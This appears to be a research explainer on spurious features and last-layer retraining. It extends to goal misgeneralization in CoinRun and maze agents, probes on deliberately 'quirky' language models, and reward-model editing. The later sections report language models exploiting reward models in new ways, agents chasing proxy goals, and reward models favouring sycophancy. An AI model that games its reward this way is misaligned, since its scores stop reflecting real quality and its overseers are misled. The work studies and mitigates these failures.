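In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, separate groups of neurons learned the proxy and the core feature. This would explain why DFR can work so well, since a new last layer can reduce the weights on one group without changing those on the other. The new layer did put less weight on the proxy's neurons relative to the core feature's neurons. Retraining helped most early in training, when the core feature was present but still weak.

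### Newer theory

These calculations assume much of what they should explain, such as the order in which the network learns the features. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyzed the whole course of training for a two-layer network under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training algorithm. Each input has d entries, all +1 or −1. The label is the XOR of the first two, the proxy is the third, and the rest are noise.

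Early in training, both features grow exponentially, but the proxy has a head start that increases with √d. Once the proxy classifies the majority with large margins, the core feature almost stops growing. The theorem applies when the minority's share of the data shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows. In that case, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, even with about as much training as a network would need to learn the XOR without a proxy.

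When the minority's share q stays constant, the proxy's margin levels off near γ = log((1 − q)/q), because a larger margin would increase the loss on the minority more than it would reduce the loss on the majority. In simulations with 100 entries and a large enough minority, the networks eventually classified both groups perfectly. They also kept the proxy, mostly in separate neurons, which is the situation DFR assumes.

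LaBonte and Muthukumar have not proved this for a whole network, but they give a formula for a simplified model of one neuron. If the core feature starts with a small weight c₀, it overtakes the proxy at time

log(√γ / c₀) / (2q(1 − q)γ)

With c₀ = 0.01, this is about 13 units of time for a minority of 10%, 59 for 1% and 404 for 0.1%. So even a tiny minority can be enough in principle, but training may end long before the core feature catches up.

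On similar data, *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) found that networks trained with Adam learned the core feature better than networks trained with SGD, and that the proxy was harder to decode from the Adam-trained networks. The threshold at which a proxy becomes harmful therefore depends on the training algorithm as well as the dataset.

### Training data without a minority

If the proxy matches the label in every training example, the data contain no evidence about which feature the designers intended. In the two-feature example, c and s are then equal in every training example, so every training margin is w₁ + w₂. The heads (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 0) all have a margin of 3 and the same loss, although the first gets every case where c and s differ wrong and the other two get every case right.

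Reweighting cannot help here because two of the four groups are empty. Group DRO has no loss to measure for them, and Just Train Twice has no conflicting examples to find. DFR, however, can take conflicting examples from a separate dataset, so it can work if the network learned the core feature and the new data separate that feature from the proxy.

The Waterbirds network trained without mismatched backgrounds could still recognize birds on plain grey. In the reversed task, again without mismatches in training, Kirichenko and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds. But these networks were pretrained, unlike the Dominoes networks, which failed to learn the hardest core feature when the proxy was perfect.

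Networks can avoid this failure even when the proxy is perfect. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) studied MNIST-CIFAR again, using a method that treats a network's highest-ranked components as its most important features, and found networks that do use the photographs. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used similar collages and changed only the activation function, the nonlinear step that a network applies to the output of each neuron. Different activation functions shifted the networks toward different parts of the collage. However, the researchers chose these functions using validation data that separated the two features, so the method still needed information about which feature was wanted.

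### Noise in the core feature

The core feature can also be a less reliable guide to the training labels than the proxy, for example because people mislabeled some images. In *Freeze then Train*, Ye, Zou and Zhang analyze this case for a linear network with two layers. The label equals a core signal plus noise of variance η_c². In training, the proxy equals the label plus noise of variance η_p², but in the test data only the noise remains. The predictor with the lowest training error gives the core feature a share of

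α = η_p² / (η_c² + η_p²)

and the proxy the rest. If the core noise has half the standard deviation of the proxy noise, α is 0.8. If it has twice the standard deviation, α is only 0.2.

Suppose the representation mixes the two features into a single number in these proportions. With α = 0.2, a new last layer has to multiply this number by 5 to restore the core signal to full size. That also multiplies the proxy's share of 0.8 by 5, so the prediction contains four times the original proxy noise. A smaller multiplier adds less noise but recovers less of the core signal.

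Ye, Zou and Zhang proved that when the core noise η_c is smaller than η_p, the error after refitting is eventually at most 1 + η_c²/η_p² times the lowest possible error, which is less than double. When the core noise is larger, the error can be many times the lowest possible.

They tested this on Waterbirds by flipping up to 10% of the labels while keeping the match between label and background at 95%. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) after refitting the last layer, measured on test images with correct labels. The groups here depend only on the background, so these figures can't be compared with those for the usual four groups.

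| Flipped labels | Pretrained features only | After standard training | With a quarter of the features frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.2 | 95.0 | 94.5 |
| 4% | 92.6 | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| 6% | 93.0 | 90.8 | 92.8 |
| 10% | 93.1 | 87.6 | 92.4 |

Standard training improves the features when the share of wrong labels is below the share of mismatched backgrounds (5%). Above 5%, it makes the features worse than they were before training, as the theory predicts. The labels used for refitting contain the same errors, but these can't explain the drop, because the pretrained features give about 93% accuracy at every noise level. On Dominoes, training raised accuracy by as much as 6.7 points or lowered it by as much as 12, depending on which feature was noisier.

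The last column shows results for the method the paper is named after, which freezes some of the pretrained features before training starts so that training on noisy labels cannot overwrite them. This recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy on Waterbirds.

Low noise does not guarantee that a network learns the core feature. In the experiment with bits, the hard feature was wrong in 10% of cases and the easy one in 20%, yet the network relied more on the easy one. The linear theory cannot explain this result because it treats both features as equally simple.

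### More data from the same distribution

A larger training set from the same distribution contains more minority examples, but proportionally more majority examples too. In the 1,000-point example, the proxy was wrong on 50 points and the core feature on 100, and the solutions based on them had squared norms of 3 and 5. With 10,000 such points, the network has to memorize 500 points if it uses the proxy and 1,000 if it uses the core feature. The squared norms become 1 + 500(0.04) = 21 and 1 + 1,000(0.04) = 41, so the proxy solution still has the smaller norm, and the gap has grown from 2 to 20. The exact optimum, which mixes the two features, also moves toward the proxy. Its coefficients change from about 0.60 on the proxy and 0.34 on the core feature to about 0.66 and 0.32.

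More data of the same kind can help if the core feature is the better predictor but harder to learn. Suppose the core feature is wrong on only 2% of the points, but using it adds 3 to the squared norm instead of 1.

| Training points | Proxy, 5% wrong | Simple core feature, 10% wrong | Complex core feature, 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 5 | 3.8 |
| 10,000 | 21 | 41 | 11 |

Fitting the data with the complex core feature becomes simpler than fitting it with the proxy at about 1,700 training points. With fewer points, the core feature's fixed complexity outweighs the memorization it avoids.

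*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) proposes a general theory with the same structure. It treats learning as data compression, which favors the rule with the smallest total number of bits. That total is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, plus the number of training examples times the average number of bits needed to correct its predictions. Small datasets favor a simple proxy because its description is short, while large ones favor a complex core feature, but only if it predicts the training labels better. The theory also suggests why pretraining helps, since a pretrained network already contains part of the description.

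In a test of the theory on colored digits, networks learned to tell small digits from large ones. The digit's shape was the core feature and its color was the proxy. As the training set grew, the networks switched from color to shape, and they switched with less training data when color was less reliable. The switch was gradual, whereas the theory predicts a sudden one.

In another version, each image also carried one of many small watermarks that identified its source. The watermarks were more predictive than the digit's shape, but a network had to memorize them one by one. Networks trained on a moderate amount of data relied on the shape, while those trained on more data switched to the watermarks. Across both versions, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

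## Agents and language models that pursue the wrong goal

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a game-playing program, by rewarding it for what its actions achieve. The last layer of the agent's network works much like a classifier's, turning a representation of the screen into a probability for each action. Researchers could therefore try last-layer retraining on an agent that pursues a proxy goal, by freezing its features and refitting only the layer that chooses actions, but no one seems to have published such a study. The available evidence is less direct. It comes from experiments that look for the intended goal inside a network and from reward models, which score the responses of language models.

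### The CoinRun agent

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end and was the only source of reward. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

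Such an agent still gets many coins by running into them. In the paper *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained this way got the coin in 59.1% of test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. This small difference may only mean that the first agent was better at staying alive.

It is less clear whether these agents represent the coin. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues examined another CoinRun agent trained with the coin at the end of each level. One direction in a middle layer responded to coins, and coins raised the network's estimate of its chance of success. A background shape that looked like a coin briefly raised this estimate from 95% to 98%. Yet this agent also ignored the coin when it was moved. When researchers repeated the analysis on levels with moved coins, they found no feature that detected coins regardless of context. But they had selected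 the features again using the new levels, so the original coin feature may have been left out only because it mattered less there.

In Langosco and colleagues' agent, a shared network feeds two heads, an actor that chooses the actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and showing or hiding the coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor took the agent through the wall all 114 times the agent reached it. The two heads had learned different proxies from the shared features, so correcting the critic would not necessarily correct the agent's behavior.

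### A maze network that tracks the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. In the tests it could be anywhere, and Mini and colleagues analyzed about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71% of them, so it was already using the intended goal much of the time. It was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was close to where the routes split.

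About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly maps onto the maze. The researchers inspected these grids and found 11 channels that marked the position of the cheese. They then ran the network on one maze while replacing these 11 channels with their values from another. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most probable action at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The network therefore uses these channels to choose its actions, mainly as information about where the cheese is.

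Setting one of the 32,768 numbers in this layer to a high value often sent the agent toward the corresponding part of the maze. The researchers measured this control by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves that lead to the target. It averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese at the target worked even better, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

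Strengthening the intended goal was harder. The researchers computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the layer's activity with and without cheese, and a similar vector for the top-right corner. They added or subtracted each vector while the agent ran.

| Vector | Added | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | No effect on cheese-seeking | Much less cheese-seeking |
| Top-right corner | More corner-seeking | No less corner-seeking |

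To repair the agent, one would add the cheese vector and subtract the corner vector, but these two edits had no effect. In the two-feature example, corresponding changes to the weights (1, 2) would fix the model. But the maze network passes the cheese signal through several more nonlinear layers before it chooses an action, so no single pair of weights sets the balance between the two goals.

### Language models trained to answer wrongly

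Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make a particular kind of mistake when it mentioned "Bob". In one set, the task was to say whether one sentence implied or contradicted another, and Bob's answer depended only on whether the second sentence contained a negation word. The researchers deliberately taught the models this proxy, which is the same one found in MultiNLI.

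They trained linear probes to recover the correct answers from Alice's prompts, then tested them on Bob's. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true case a higher score than a false one, so 0.5 is chance. The floor was a probe trained on Bob's answers, and the ceiling was one trained on correct answers to Alice's prompts. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling. In a harder test, they trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best type then scored 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, which is about 75% of the gap. It recovered 86% on the negation questions but only 40% on a set of science questions.

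Probes transferred best from the middle layers, while those in later layers sometimes reproduced the model's wrong answers. The final layer still encoded the correct answers, since a probe trained there with the correct answers to Bob's questions scored 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's. As with DFR, the information was present, but finding it reliably in the last layer required examples in which the correct answer differed from the model's.

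These models had to keep the correct answer available because they needed it for Alice, whereas a model whose proxy always works in training can do without it. The fine-tuning method also mattered. In the harder test, the best probes recovered 76% of the gap when fine-tuning changed only a small set of added weights and 69% when it changed the whole network. A probe also does not change the model's own answers.

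### Editing the last layer of a reward model

Many developers train language models with a reward model, which learns from human preferences to score responses. The language model then learns to produce responses that score highly. Many reward models compute the score as w·h, where h is the final representation and w is a list of weights, like the last layer of a two-class classifier. Common proxies for quality are length, a confident tone and agreement with the user.

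Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, edit w directly. They assembled 1,203 pairs of responses, each containing a good response and a "hacked" one of similar length and structure with a specific flaw, such as a fake authority or a missing caveat. For each flaw they want to correct, they take the training pairs in which the reward model prefers the hacked response, and average the differences between the two representations. Scaled to length 1, this average gives a direction v. For a single flaw, the new weights are

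w_new = w − α(w·v)v

where α sets the strength of the edit. In the two-feature example, let the good response have features (1, −1) and the hacked one (−1, 1). The weights (1, 2) give the hacked response the higher score, 1 against −1. With α = 1, the weights become (1.5, 1.5) and both responses score 0. With α = 2, they become (2, 1), and the good response wins by 1 to −1. This may be why the best values of α were all above 1, from 1.1 to 2.5.

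The researchers tested eight reward models and corrected the three or four professional-domain flaws on which each model did worst. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the models preferred the good response, averaged across models. RM-Bench is a separate benchmark.

| Test pairs | Original | Fine-tuned | Edited last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected flaws | 62.3 | 69.6 | 86.2 |
| Other flaws | 79.9 | 82.1 | 80.9 |
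| RM-Bench, hard questions | 56.4 | 57.0 | 61.7 |

The gain on the corrected flaws is 24 points, although the paper's summary gives 21.1. The data split implies only about 20 training pairs per flaw. Fine-tuning used pairs from the same training set, mixed with five times as many ordinary preference pairs, so it might have worked better with a smaller share of ordinary pairs. Liu, Bo and colleagues did not train a language model with the edited reward models.

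In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) removed a direction from h instead of w, which has the same effect when the last layer is linear. They found the direction for length by comparing long and short correct answers to the same math questions. They tested the edit by having five reward models pick the best of 64 answers to new questions. Removing the direction cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Similar edits reduced the models' bias against expressions of uncertainty, but this kind of edit works less well on some other proxies.

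The reward models preferred the user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time on questions they could otherwise answer. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this preference without reducing agreement with correct suggestions or causing other problems. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement shares a direction with useful information. Retraining the last layer cannot separate two features that always vary together in the representation.

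A reward model also faces a problem that an image classifier usually doesn't, because training keeps pushing the language model toward responses that the reward model scores highly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a reward model retrained to resist known exploits. The language model still learned to exploit it, mostly in new ways. The language model's results on a separate evaluation rose at first and then fell, while its reward kept rising.

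### Preference training without a list of groups

Waterbirds has one binary proxy and a binary label, which make four groups. If responses vary in ten binary proxies, such as length (long or short), there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 groups, and many may have no examples. Researchers also have to identify all ten proxies. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) notes that earlier methods generally handle a single bias and require researchers to identify it first.

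Group DRO has a counterpart in preference training. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a 2024 method, Group Robust Preference Optimization, that computes a separate loss for each preference dataset and trains for the worst-case weighting of these losses. The method is meant to serve people with different preferences, so its groups don't separate a proxy from quality. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) reweights each batch of preference pairs toward the worst distribution within a set distance of the training data, so it needs no group labels. However, as with the wider family of such methods, the worst distribution may have little to do with the proxy.

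Other methods choose or weight individual pairs. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies *patterning* to reward models, estimating how each preference pair affects a chosen behavior and reweighting the pairs accordingly. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) selects ties, which are pairs of equally good responses. If two tied responses differ only in the proxy s, their scores w₁c + w₂s differ by w₂ times the difference in s, so training the model to score them equally pushes w₂ toward zero. The paper builds on work by Moya and colleagues (2026), who attribute reliance on the proxy to the preference distribution itself, so more pairs of the same kind would not remove it. Both methods still require someone to specify the unwanted behavior.

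For agents, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) replaces groups with game levels. An agent's regret on a level is the best achievable reward minus the reward it gets, and training aims to

minimize over agents the maximum over levels of the expected regret

The paper proves that an agent that approximately maximizes average reward can still pursue a proxy goal, while one that approximately minimizes its largest regret cannot. In simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on random levels, though they did not always find the ideal agent. The levels don't need labels, but the proxy goal must conflict with the intended one in some of them, and the reward must be correct in those levels.

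### How much data does it take to redirect a goal?

If a network already represents the intended goal, a few examples where that goal conflicts with the proxy should be enough to redirect it. The reward model results support this most directly, since about 20 pairs per flaw were enough to find useful edits. Results from CoinRun also give some support. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah, Varma and colleagues placed coins anywhere in the last 20% of each level, and the agent then learned to find them anywhere.

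But these CoinRun agents saw the varied coins throughout training, so the results show how to prevent a proxy goal but give little evidence about how to correct one. Even 2% of the 100,000 training levels is about 2,000 levels. The maze agent needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, and the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

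Researchers also know little about what further training does to a goal an agent has already learned. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about successive training stages and studies the question with agents from over 100 training pipelines in over 250 new environments. A more direct test would freeze all of the trained CoinRun agent except its actor, refit the actor on a few levels with moved coins, and do the same with an untrained network for comparison.
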